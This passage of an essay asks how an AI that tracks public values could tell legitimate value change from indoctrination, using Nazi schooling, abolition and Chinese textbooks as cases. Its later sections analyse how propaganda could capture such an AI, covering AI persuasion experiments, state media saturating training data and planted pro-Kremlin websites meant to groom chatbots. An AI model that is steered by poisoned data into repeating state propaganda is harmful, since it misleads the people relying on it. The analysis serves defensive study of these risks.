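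The survey evidence is also hard to interpret. In a 2012 working paper, Voigtländer and Voth found that 6.7% of respondents in the former American occupation zone were committed antisemites, against 3.9% in the British zone and 3.0% in the Soviet zone. The figure for the French zone was 7.6%, but the data there covered only a few towns. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that the British did better because they concentrated on senior Nazis, which Germans considered fairer than the Americans' mass screening. The difference between the British and American zones also appeared within 100 kilometres of their shared border.

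This comparison has the weaknesses Kelly found in other comparisons between places, and forty years of communist rule followed the occupation in the Soviet zone. German values certainly changed after 1945, but nobody can say with confidence how much of the change the Allies caused.

### Campaigning against slavery

In 1787 a small committee in London began organising against the slave trade. Campaigners printed pamphlets, gave up sugar grown by enslaved people, and circulated a diagram of a ship packed with captives. In 1792 alone, Parliament received more than 500 petitions against the trade. It banned the trade in 1807, and in 1833 it passed an act to end slavery in most British colonies. Enslaved people contributed by revolting, and some who had gained their freedom published accounts of their lives.

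Much of this material was propaganda in the sense defined earlier. An AI that ignored every change that propaganda caused would have made a false rejection here and kept siding with the slave owners.

### Asking people beforehand

The simplest criterion is earlier endorsement, which accepts a change if people would have agreed to it beforehand. Parfit's young Russian nobleman relied on it when he asked his wife to hold him to his youthful ideals. The criterion protects people from anyone who plans to replace their values and then point to their satisfaction with the result.

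However, it also lets people reject a change because of their existing prejudices. The Americans concealed the purpose of re-education because they expected Germans to refuse. Slave owners would have refused abolition, while the people they enslaved would have accepted it at once, so the answer depends on whose agreement the AI seeks. People who are mistaken about right and wrong rarely agree in advance to be corrected, since they don't think they are mistaken.

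A better version of the criterion is whether people would have accepted the method. An English merchant in 1780 might have opposed abolition and still agreed that he ought to know what happened on slave ships. Far fewer people would agree to be deceived, or to let their opponents decide which books they could read, but some would. A parent who thinks children owe the government obedience may gladly let a ministry choose all the children's books, and the criterion then permits indoctrination because the parent consented.

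### Asking people afterwards

Later endorsement has the advantage that people know what it is like to live with the new values. Someone who has learned to care about the suffering of strangers can compare that with not caring, whereas before the change she could only guess what caring would be like.

Successful indoctrination also produces approval. The philosopher John Christman tried to address this problem by considering the history of a desire as well as its content. Killmister explains in *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation* that Christman's test is whether a person would feel alienated from a desire if she reflected on how she came to have it. Suppose a woman wants a slice of cheesecake and then learns that a hypnotist planted the craving. If the discovery makes the craving feel foreign to her, it is not autonomous, meaning not truly her own.

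Some former Hitler Youth members would have rejected their training under this test. Alfons Heck, for example, evidently came to see his upbringing as something done to him. But a person can learn to approve of the process. In Killmister's example, Meredith decides to have surgery after her older partner says he would find her more attractive with larger breasts. If she has fully absorbed the belief that women should try to please men in this way, she may also approve of the upbringing that taught it to her.

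Killmister thinks this objection to Christman is weaker than it looks. If Meredith's upbringing shaped only some of her values, she can use the others to criticise it. If it shaped all of them, she has no separate, uncorrupted self whose verdict could count against hers. The first half of this reply is more useful to an AI than the second. Most German children had also learned something about fairness or kindness, and an AI could have asked whether they thought their hatred was consistent with it. The second half implies that the more completely a government reshaped people's values, the less reason the AI would have to object.

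Christman adds that the person must not have been under the influence of anything that prevents self-reflection, such as uncontrollable rage, hallucinogenic drugs or a lack of basic education. He also mentions manipulation but, as Killmister complains, does not say what counts as manipulation, which the AI needs to know.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes a further difficulty. If a person's approval makes a desire her own, something must make that approval her own too. A second layer of approval raises the same question, and so does every layer after it.

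The result also depends on when the AI asks. Kater reports that satisfaction with denazification in the American zone fell from about 57% in 1946 to 17% in 1949, and that 40% of those surveyed in 1953 considered it harmful. An AI that asked Germans in 1949 whether they approved of how the Allies were treating them would have concluded that re-education was illegitimate. Their grandchildren would probably have approved, but they had been educated in a democratic state's schools, so an opponent of democracy could dismiss their approval as the product of indoctrination.

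### Looking at how the change came about

Process criteria depend on what happened to people, not on whether they approve. The AI researcher Nora Ammann calls a change of values legitimate or illegitimate according to how it came about, whether or not the new values are good. In one of her examples, Daniel suspects that he is missing something in jazz, goes to concerts for several weeks, and comes to love it. Elsa also comes to love jazz, but only because she joins a cult that worships it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members.

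Ammann thinks the main difference is self-determination. Daniel chose the process and could have slowed, redirected or stopped it at any point, while the cult took most of that control from Elsa. By this standard, Nazi schooling fails because children could not leave it, and most conversions to abolitionism pass because nobody had to read the pamphlets. Parliament later forced slave owners to free people, but that constrained their conduct and was not a method of changing their minds.

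Allied re-education gives a mixed result. People could choose whether to visit an American information centre, but they were often made to visit concentration camps. Even in the voluntary programmes, people can't easily redirect a process when someone is hiding its purpose from them.

Alfred Mele, another philosopher of autonomy, gives a more exact condition. He imagines a dean who wishes that Beth, a philosopher with a full life outside work, were more like her tireless colleague Ann. The dean has Beth's brain secretly altered, and afterwards her values match Ann's exactly. Nothing in their present states of mind distinguishes the two women, so Mele concludes that the difference must lie in their histories. In Killmister's summary, Mele treats an attitude as compelled if it meets all of these conditions:

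1. It came from an outside force that bypassed the person's own critical judgement.
2. The person is practically unable to get rid of it or weaken it.
3. She did not arrange the bypassing herself. Odysseus, who had his crew keep him on board as they passed the Sirens, therefore doesn't count.
4. She has no other attitudes, now or from before, that would support it, unless they were compelled too.

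Mele's example of compelled belief is a child whose parents describe the torments of hell so vividly that she can never question the existence of God. A six-year-old in a Nazi school could meet all four conditions as well. The second condition would be hard for an AI to apply, however, because it concerns the future. In 1938 nobody could know which pupils would be unable to give up their prejudice and which would drop it after the war.

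### Why early teaching can't wait for consent

Killmister's more basic objection is that Mele's test would condemn much of ordinary early education. Small children cannot yet judge what adults teach them, so any teaching bypasses their judgement. Many of the results, such as respect for other people's needs, are practically permanent. Even trust in evidence begins this way, because somebody had to instil it before the child could reason about whether to accept it.

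Killmister argues that Mele's fourth condition does not solve this problem. An adult may endorse what her parents taught her, but she does so with habits of reasoning that adults also instilled in her. If those habits are compelled, they cannot make the other things she was taught legitimate. An AI that used this test on the German children of 1938 would therefore have rejected their respect for other people on the same grounds as their racial hatred.

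Parents can't wait for children to consent before teaching them values, because a child taught no values until she was old enough to choose would lack the patience or curiosity to choose well. The test of earlier endorsement can't be applied to a newborn, who hasn't endorsed anything yet, and a strict requirement of self-determination would rule out teaching her to share.

One way to save the process criterion is to judge early teaching by what it leaves the child able to do. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* argues that autonomous people need not be the ultimate source of their values, as long as they can assess them critically. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Mele himself requires that people be able to reflect on their desires and change them as a result. A school may then teach children that cruelty is wrong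 before they can argue about it, provided that by eighteen they can do so and know where to find people who disagree with their teachers.

The Chinese textbooks show that indoctrination has to be judged lesson by lesson. The government wrote the lessons on protecting the environment and on the Communist Party's leading role, made both part of a compulsory course, and tested students on them in the university entrance exam. But a Chinese student can argue much more safely about how much to spend on clean air than about whether the party should govern. The environmental lessons barely affected students' views, but if they had worked, an AI could have had good grounds to follow that change while ignoring a shift towards trust in one-party rule.

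The lessons on minorities are harder to classify. A national identity that includes everyone might encourage respect, or it might teach minorities that their own identity should come second. An AI couldn't tell which without asking members of those minorities in conditions where they could answer freely.

### Letting the values face their rivals

John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that people have so often been wrong about what is right that they should protect their ability to change their minds. His argument suggests that a value-tracking AI should follow a change in values only if it survives when people are free to hear the case against it.

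The German data offer some support. In the same working paper, Voigtländer and Voth checked whether Nazi teaching had less effect in towns where many people had voted for the Social Democrats or Communists in the 1920s. For people born between 1920 and 1939, their estimates imply roughly

extra hostility = 0.57 − 1.3 × left-wing share of the vote

on the scale from 1 to 7. In a town with the average left-wing share of 17%, the extra hostility was about 0.35 points. Where the share was highest, at about 35%, it was only about 0.12 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. This is another comparison between places, so it calls for the usual caution, but it fits the idea that hearing a different view at home or from neighbours protected some children.

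Survival still doesn't prove that a value is good. Some Germans who had been through Nazi schools were still committed antisemites half a century later, although they could have learned better, so indoctrinated beliefs sometimes pass the test. Good values can also lose an open contest, for example to a better-funded opponent.

Democratic values in West Germany also did not have to compete with all their rivals. The Socialist Reich Party, a successor to the Nazi party, won 11% of the vote in Lower Saxony in 1951, and the authorities banned it the following year. The criterion, applied strictly, would count that ban against the new democracy. One could defend the ban by arguing that a party that would abolish free argument has no claim to its protection, but that defence rests on the party's aims rather than on whether its ideas could survive.

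A guardian AI also couldn't wait fifty years for the result, but it could observe at the time whether a movement's sponsors let their opponents argue back. British abolitionists had to argue against planters and merchants who paid for pamphlets of their own. In the United States, the defenders of slavery avoided the argument, and several Southern states made it a crime to circulate abolitionist writing. Censorship makes agreement with the censor weak evidence that he is right, though it doesn't prove him wrong.

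### Checking the facts

A tracker could also reject a change of values that depends on false claims. This test needs less moral judgement than the others, because an AI can check many facts without deciding what is good. For example, antisemites claimed during the First World War that few German Jews were serving at the front. The army ordered a census of its Jewish personnel, supposedly to answer the charge, and never published the results. An AI with access to the figures could have told people who resented Jews for this reason whether the claim was true.

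A false claim by a value's supporters counts against the value only if the value depends on that claim. Some abolitionists promised that free workers would produce sugar more cheaply than enslaved ones. In Jamaica, sugar production fell after emancipation, but most opponents of slavery would hardly have changed their minds on learning this. So the AI has to estimate what people would value if they knew the truth, as Yudkowsky proposed.

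People's values also affect which facts they accept. Kater describes a 1945 conversation between the English poet Stephen Spender and Haecker, a law student in Bonn who considered himself an opponent of the Nazis. Haecker called the persecution of the Jews stupid but insisted that Germans belonged to a superior race. When Spender brought up Belsen and Buchenwald, Haecker replied that such things were humanly impossible. He protected a belief about race by denying the evidence, and he might have rejected a correction from an AI in the same way.

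True statements can also mislead. The Chinese textbooks correctly taught that villagers elect their village heads, and a student might draw the doubtful conclusion that China is democratic. A value-tracking AI that checked each sentence separately would find nothing wrong.

The deepest problem is that many values don't rest on factual claims. Someone who believes that Jews matter less than other people might still believe it with full information. The belief that everyone matters equally is not a factual finding either, so checking facts can't settle the disagreement.

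### Judging the new values directly

The last candidate is to judge the new values by their content and reject any change that would violate other people's rights. Unlike the alternatives, this criterion is based on what the victims are owed. German Jews had a right not to be murdered, however sincerely their neighbours had come to hate them, and even if that hatred had arisen through free discussion.

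This criterion gives a clear answer on Nazi schooling, but applying it to abolition requires already knowing which claims to rights are valid. Slave owners also appealed to rights, and when Parliament freed the people they held, it granted the owners £20 million in compensation for their lost property and paid the enslaved nothing. An AI told in 1780 to protect everyone's existing rights could have opposed abolition as theft. To reach the right answer, it would have needed to know that a person cannot be property, which is what the campaign was trying to establish.

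The criterion is therefore only as good as its list of rights and of who holds them. People still disagree about what they owe to animals and to future generations, and a list that an AI company wrote today would lock in the company's answers. A short list would reduce this danger. It might forbid killing, enslaving or expelling people, or taking away their citizenship because of who they are, and leave everything else open. But it would give no guidance on changes that threaten none of these harms, such as East Germans' support for the welfare state or Chinese students' trust in officials.

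### How the criteria sort the cases

The table assumes that an AI should have rejected what Nazi schools taught, and should have followed the turn to democracy after 1945, the abolition of slavery, greater concern for the environment, and the results of ordinary moral teaching in early childhood. It marks any verdict that conflicts with these judgements as wrong. The Chinese column covers only the environment and is filled in as if the lessons had worked.

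| Criterion | Nazi schooling | Allied re-education | Chinese lessons on the environment | Abolition | Early moral teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier endorsement | Probably reject | Reject (wrong) | Probably follow | Depends on whether enslaved people count | No answer |
| Later endorsement | Follow, among those it convinced (wrong) | Reject if asked in 1949 (wrong) | Follow | Follow | Follow |
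| Endorsement of the process (Christman) | Depends on how complete the teaching was | Unclear | Unclear | Follow | Usually follow |
| Self-determination (Ammann) | Reject | Mixed | Reject if strict (wrong) | Follow | Reject if strict (wrong) |
| Absence of compulsion (Mele) | Reject where the prejudice is fixed | Mostly follow for adults | Follow | Follow | Reject (wrong) |
| Capacity to criticise the teaching later | Reject | Follow | Follow | Follow | Follow |
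| Survival under free access to rival views | Mostly reject, but decades late | Follow, though a ban removed one rival | Unknown | Follow | Usually follow |
| No dependence on false claims | Reject the lies, no answer on people's worth | Follow | Follow | Follow | Mostly no answer |
| Respect for other people's rights | Reject | Follow | Follow | Follow, if nobody can be property | Follow |

Two criteria, the capacity to criticise the teaching later and respect for other people's rights, give no wrong answers in these cases. This is limited evidence for them, because there are only five cases and it is easy to favour a criterion that fits the cases one already has in mind. The verdict on re-education also relies partly on what happened after the occupation, when West Germans could publicly attack everything the Allies had done.

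### Process against content

A long-running dispute among philosophers of autonomy bears directly on the choice. On procedural accounts, a person's values are her own if she came to hold them, or reflects on them, in the right way, whatever those values are. Substantive accounts add conditions, such as being free of other people's control when forming one's plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the standard complaint that, on substantive accounts, people can count as autonomous only if they live in ways the theorist approves of.

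Relying on process is attractive because a value-tracking AI could do it without having a complete morality of its own. People could go on disagreeing about religion or the family, and the AI would only check that nobody was winning by force or deception. But free discussion can produce terrible values. Leading scientists, writers and clergymen signed the antisemitic petition of 1881, although no ministry had indoctrinated them and they were in a better position than most Germans to find the opposing arguments. A tracker that looked only at process would have had little reason to discount their signatures.

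Judging a change of values by its process can also rule out changes that almost everyone would welcome. Ammann accepts that her account would forbid pressing a magic button that made everyone peaceful, unless each person had a way to back out. She considers this drawback necessary to avoid much worse outcomes.

Mele's story about Beth shows why this drawback may be worth accepting. Her new devotion to philosophy violates nobody else's rights, so a tracker that checked only whether new values were harmful to others could approve of what the dean did to her. It could also approve of turning a whole population into contented philosophers. Someone who defends judging values by their content could reply that Beth has rights too, including a right not to have her mind altered in secret. That is correct, but such a right restricts how values may be changed, so the defender would be relying on a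 test of process as well as content.

A middle position in the autonomy literature is that some moral content is acceptable if reasonable people with different outlooks could all agree to it. A value-tracking AI might then have a few fixed protections that apply however people's values change, and otherwise judge changes by how they came about. The AI would still hold moral views of its own, because someone has to decide who counts as reasonable, and a Nazi official would have decided differently. But an AI with no moral views would have no grounds to object to the petitioners of 1881, and it seems better for designers to state a few commitments openly than to hide them in a definition of "manipulation".

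### Legitimacy in degrees

Much of the difficulty comes from demanding a yes-or-no answer. Ammann allows that legitimacy may come in degrees. In one of Ammann's examples, Finley starts to love jazz after a company's recommendation algorithm shows them many jazz videos. Finley didn't choose this as Daniel did, and the company wanted to make money, but nobody coerced Finley as the cult coerced Elsa. Allied re-education and most school systems also fall between Daniel's case and Elsa's.

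A tracker could give partial weight to a partly legitimate change, but a discount applied every year would only slow its adoption of the new values. Suppose an AI considers a change only 20% legitimate and so moves one-fifth of the remaining distance towards the public's new values each year. After ten years it will have covered 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, of the original distance. To keep the weight partial, the AI would have to remember where the new values came from and stop after the first fifth, however long people went on holding them. It would also need a way to lift that limit if people later reconsidered the values freely and decided to keep them.

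A single score may be too crude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers treat autonomy as having separate dimensions, and a person can have it in one part of life and lack it in another. A smoker may run the rest of her life well but be unable to control her smoking. The same could be true of a generation. In the occupation surveys, young Germans were unusually prejudiced against Jews but about as keen as their elders to elect the leaders of youth clubs. An AI could reasonably have trusted their views on the clubs while giving very little weight to their views on Jews.

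## Propaganda aimed at the tracking AI itself

The Nazis taught children to hate Jews because they wanted a population that would support or at least tolerate persecution. They had no AI to influence, but if a guardian AI followed people's measured preferences, anyone who could change the measurement could change what the AI did, so propaganda would be much more useful to its sponsors.

Elections already reward persuasion, but the winner holds office for a limited term and has to work through officials and courts that can refuse. A guardian AI might act immediately, and with more power than any government. Propagandists also wouldn't have to persuade anyone if they could corrupt the AI's evidence about what people want.

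Research on today's chatbots can show how propaganda reaches people and AI systems, but we can only infer what it would do to a tracking AI, because these chatbots don't take their goals from public opinion.

### The price of a majority

Suppose an AI serves 100 million people, 48% of whom favour some policy, and it will adopt the policy once support passes a threshold. A campaign then needs

conversions = (threshold − current support) × population

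If the AI follows the majority, just over 2 million conversions are enough to capture it. If it requires two-thirds, the campaign needs about 18.7 million, more than nine times as many. The higher threshold makes the AI harder to capture, but it also delays good reforms.

A government could get the same result by stopping the AI from counting its opponents. If it frightened just over 4 million of them into silence, or took away their citizenship, most of the remaining 96 million people would be in favour. To reach two-thirds, it would have to exclude 28 million.

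An AI that follows average opinion has no threshold, so a campaign gains a little influence with every small shift in opinion rather than all of it at once.

The example leaves out most of what makes persuasion difficult. It assumes that all opponents are equally easy to convert, that nobody campaigns against the policy, and that no supporters turn against it. It also ignores backlash, such as the stronger German identity that followed American bans on teaching German. It does leave out one factor that would make persuasion easier, which is that converts might persuade their friends.

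### Persuading people with AI

AI can now change people's opinions more effectively than expert humans, at least in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

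| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did paid research beforehand and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching included practice against the AI that had beaten them.

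The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much information it could deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. A propagandist with a weak case could therefore still benefit from the technology.

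Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to different groups of humans. At the 48% rate, the campaign in the example could win its 2 million converts with about 4.2 million conversations. Under the two-thirds rule, it would need about 39 million conversations, one with each of three-quarters of all opponents. These estimates are too low, because some participants would have changed their answers anyway and all of them had volunteered for paid research.

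A tracker that judged people by their actions would still be vulnerable to this kind of campaign. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by only 6.6 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations raised the share of people who signed real petitions by more than 10 percentage points. The conversations that changed attitudes most were not generally the ones that changed behaviour most, so a campaign might need different methods depending on whether the tracker measured attitudes or behaviour.

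### How long the effects last

Most of the change in attitudes disappeared within months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, but declines this large are unlikely to depend on the details of the analysis.

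Earlier studies followed participants for less time and reported more persistent effects. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that dialogues with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, but they followed up after only two months. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, found that 36–42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. In the new study, 14% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months.

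If conversions faded as fast as the average effect, the campaign in the example would need about 30 million conversations to keep 2 million converts. Even if it talked to all 52 million opponents, it would keep only about 3.5 million, far short of what the two-thirds rule requires. But the sponsor could hold the conversations in the week before the AI measured opinion. If the AI then did something irreversible, its action would stand even if the converts later changed their minds back.

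Repeated conversations might have a more lasting effect, though Hackenburg and colleagues leave that question to future research. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks while an AI helped them judge whether news was true. The AI improved their accuracy each time, but they became less accurate on items they judged alone. The study tested skill rather than attitudes, but it suggests an effect can recur in every session without accumulating.

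None of these experiments involved indoctrination, which in Nazi Germany took years of schooling. Hackenburg's participants were adults who had one short conversation about a policy and could hear the other side afterwards. We therefore can't infer from the experiments how an AI would affect children it taught every day for ten years. They are better evidence on whether someone could shift a poll, which may be all it takes to capture a tracking AI.

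### State media in the training data

A tracker might infer people's values from their writing instead of asking them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from huge amounts of text, mostly from the internet. A government that controls much of the text in a language could influence such an AI without changing anyone's mind.

Chinese state media already seem to influence chatbots in this way. Waight, Yang and colleagues (*State media control influences large language models*, 2026) searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for passages from about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found substantial overlap in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese portion and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share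 ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of this writing had spread elsewhere.

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by further training Llama 2, which anyone can download and modify, on scripted news. After 6,400 examples, almost 80% of its answers to Chinese questions were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Training on other Chinese text had a smaller effect in the same direction. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model called China a democracy, whereas the original had called it autocratic.

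Commercial models show a matching pattern. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions about China in Chinese and English. Research assistants then compared the answers without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions unrelated to China. Across 37 other countries, models tended to describe a government more favourably in its own language if its press was less free.

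The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, and companies don't publish what they train their models on. Chinese speakers may also write more favourably about their government because they sincerely approve of it. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, and base their argument on how well the results fit together. The Llama experiment provides the strongest evidence of cause, but it used a small model that had been trained on little Chinese text before.

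A value-tracking AI needs to distinguish sincere approval of a government from approval written by the state. Praise from millions of people is evidence of their values if they mean it, but if they copied it from official articles, it is evidence of what the propaganda department wants. Censorship makes the problem worse by removing opposing views. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model for European languages, makes this point about Russian web pages on LGBT rights, which mostly express the state's view because Russian law suppresses the alternatives. An AI that counted opinions on those pages would be measuring preference falsification on a national scale.

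Speakers of less common languages are more exposed. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), Li, Haider and colleagues measured how much of the text in FineWeb, another large training collection, comes from state media. The share is 0.2–0.6% in English but 17.8% in Uyghur, and state-controlled outlets supply more than half of the Uyghur share. So a tracker could have very good evidence about the values of English speakers but much worse evidence about those of Uyghurs, who have more reason to fear a government that speaks for them.

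Among English pages from state media, the share from controlled outlets, as opposed to independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The late jump came mainly from independent publishers blocking the programs that collect web pages, presumably to protect their work from AI companies. This left a larger share of the training text to governments. The rise is less steep, from 33% to 82%, under older judgements about which outlets are independent.

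### Planted websites

Since 2025 researchers have argued about whether Russia can change chatbots' answers by publishing propaganda for them to find. The argument centres on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publishes more than 3 million articles a year, apparently with few human readers. Its text could reach a chatbot through training or through retrieval, in which the chatbot searches the web before answering. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found Pravda articles in Common Crawl, a web archive that many AI developers use for training.

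In March 2025 the company NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes this, criticising NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and not publishing all of them. The researchers gave 13 prompts to four chatbots. Of the 416 answers, only 5% supported the false claims and 8% cited Pravda sites, nearly always in response to very specific questions that reliable news outlets had not covered. The researchers found little evidence of successful manipulation and attributed the problem to data voids, topics on which little trustworthy information exists.

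Later studies produced very different numbers, largely because they asked about different things:

- **Topics with a data void:** GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false pro-Kremlin claims in about 70% of answers. GDI, which researches disinformation, deliberately chose topics that mainstream media had not covered.
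- **Claims from one propaganda organisation:** The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, about one in six supported the claims, 31% used them without naming their origin, and 52% refuted them.
- **Questions about an election:** Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia's parliamentary election. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The share did not rise before the vote, and they attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants search.

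An answer can cite a source without endorsing its claims, so the Latvian figures don't show that a third of the Russian answers were propaganda. Together, the studies suggest that planted websites have little effect on answers about well-covered topics but can have a large effect where no other sources are available. The two explanations are compatible, because a propagandist can look for data voids and fill them.

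There is better evidence that people try to influence AI than that they succeed. Lautman, in *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, summarises Bloomberg's reporting on leaked Russian plans for fake reference sites meant to end up in training data. One operation aimed at Germany involved more than 200,000 web pages and set monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. Contractors have a reason to exaggerate their results, so the quotas don't prove that the method works. But they show that people were willing to pay for influence over chatbots, and a tracker with real power would be a far more valuable target.

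Most of these tests concern false claims about events. A tracker would also need to know what people want, and data voids on that subject are probably common because many groups have never been surveyed on most questions. If an AI had to infer a small minority's wishes from the web, a few hundred fake community sites might provide most of its evidence.

### Requiring AI to teach an official ideology

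A government can also order AI companies to promote its views. China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, its answers closely matched the government's political preferences, as Waight and colleagues note. China also has an app, Xuexi Qiangguo, that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine through approved articles. The app is not an AI tutor, but an AI tutor could deliver the same material and answer pupils' objections.

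Alice, the Russian company Yandex's AI assistant, supported Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its answers in Russian, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. The Czech article doesn't describe the test behind that figure, which also can't show whether the cause was a legal requirement, the company's caution or the Russian text used to train Alice.

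These examples cover what AI systems say but not how it affects users. The Chinese politics textbooks had a median persuasion rate of 8%, which gives a rough idea of what compulsory lessons can achieve. If a course had that effect on everyone in the example, support would rise from 48% to about 52.2%. That would be enough to sway an AI that follows the majority but not one that requires two-thirds support.

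The course would take a long time to produce a majority because only pupils attend it. Former pupils would have to make up 48% of adults, which would take about 29 years if one adult in sixty is replaced each year, as assumed earlier. With a persuasion rate of 20%, it would take about 12 years. Both estimates assume the effect lasts for life. A tutor that adapted its arguments to each child might be more persuasive than a textbook, or teenagers might learn to ignore it.

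This route is slow, but it gives the government more than favourable survey answers, because an AI that checked whether people really held their views would find that many of them did. The same AI model might also teach the children and later measure their values, which would give its owner control over both. Private companies could do this too. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers of persuasive AI, who decide which positions their models will argue for, may gain power.

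### Reasons to think the fear is overstated

Persuasion at this scale is much harder than it looks in the experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people rarely spend 14 minutes debating policy with a stranger unless someone pays them, and that a message's reach often matters more than its persuasiveness. Existing attitudes and limited attention have always made lasting changes of opinion difficult, and AI doesn't obviously remove either obstacle.

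Opponents can also use AI. Suppose both sides in the example talk to everyone who disagrees with them and convert 48%. The supporters gain about 25 million people and lose about 23 million, which leaves them with 49.9%, still just short of a majority. In general, equally effective campaigns turn support s into

new support = s + p × (1 − 2s)

where p is the share that each side converts. As long as p is below one half, support moves towards 50% without crossing it. That is reassuring if the AI requires two-thirds. If it follows the majority, equal campaigns leave it close to a tie, where a small advantage decides the result. If opponents had only human persuaders, who converted 34%, support would rise to about 56.6%.

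Competition between campaigns can help even when they are unequal, since people who hear both sides may find the weaker arguments less convincing. But competition protects a tracker only where opponents are free to campaign. Germans who disagreed with the Nazi curriculum after 1933 could not publish a rival textbook, and a government that licensed every AI tutor could similarly prevent its opponents from offering a rival tutor.

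## What a tracker would need in order to resist

A government that bans rival campaigns leaves a value-tracking AI with only one side's evidence, so the AI would need safeguards of its own. Nobody has tried the eight safeguards below on a guardian AI, and the claims about what they would have caught in Germany, China or Britain are inferences from research on people. Each safeguard would tend to slow the AI's acceptance of reform as well as propaganda.

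### A record of values from before the programme

An AI can't tell how much a campaign has changed people's views unless it knows what those views were beforehand. The American occupation surveys lacked this baseline, since nobody had asked Germans comparable questions before 1933.

Voigtländer and Voth used votes for antisemitic parties between 1890 and 1912 as a substitute, but the record was patchy. It covers all 264 of their towns only if every town without an antisemitic candidate is counted as having no antisemitic voters. Leaving out those towns reduced the number to 160, and only 46 had candidates in at least three of the six elections. The votes still showed that some of the prejudice was older than the Nazis. Similarly, election results from the 1920s showed that support for the left was already strong in what became East Germany before communist rule.

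A guardian AI could prepare a much better record. It would ask people of every age about many subjects, interview extra members of small minorities, and store copies where no single government could alter them. It would also have to keep the wording of its questions constant. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that the phrasing and order of questions partly create the preferences that surveys record. The hardest part is knowing what to ask, since few pollsters in 1925, for example, would have thought to check whether Germans wanted Jews to remain citizens.

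With such a record, an AI would have noticed the effect of Nazi schooling within a few years. It would also have noticed abolition, which departed sharply from what most English people thought in 1780. Noticing both does little harm as long as the AI treats a departure only as a reason to look more closely. If it instead treats the old values as correct, it will reject every reform.

### Monitoring by age and exposure

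An AI with a record can then check whether a change is concentrated among people who went through a particular programme. This doesn't take many interviews. In Voigtländer and Voth's data, 3.6% of other Germans were committed antisemites, and the adjusted gap of 5.8 points puts the share among those born in the 1930s at 9.4%. The number of people needed in each group to detect such a gap is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

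where p1 and p2 are the two shares. The 1.96 comes from allowing a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no real difference (5% significance), and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists (80% power). With the German figures,

n = 7.84 × (0.0347 + 0.0852) / 0.058² ≈ 280

So 560 interviews would probably have been enough. The survey itself had roughly 750 people born in the 1930s.

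The AI would have needed far more people to detect a smaller effect, about 890 in each group if the gap had been half as large. It would also need more if interviewers questioned several people in the same town, because neighbours tend to give similar answers. With 20 people per town and a correlation of 0.05 between their answers, the requirement nearly doubles, from 280 to about 546. An AI that ran a hundred such comparisons would get about five false alarms even if no programme had any effect.

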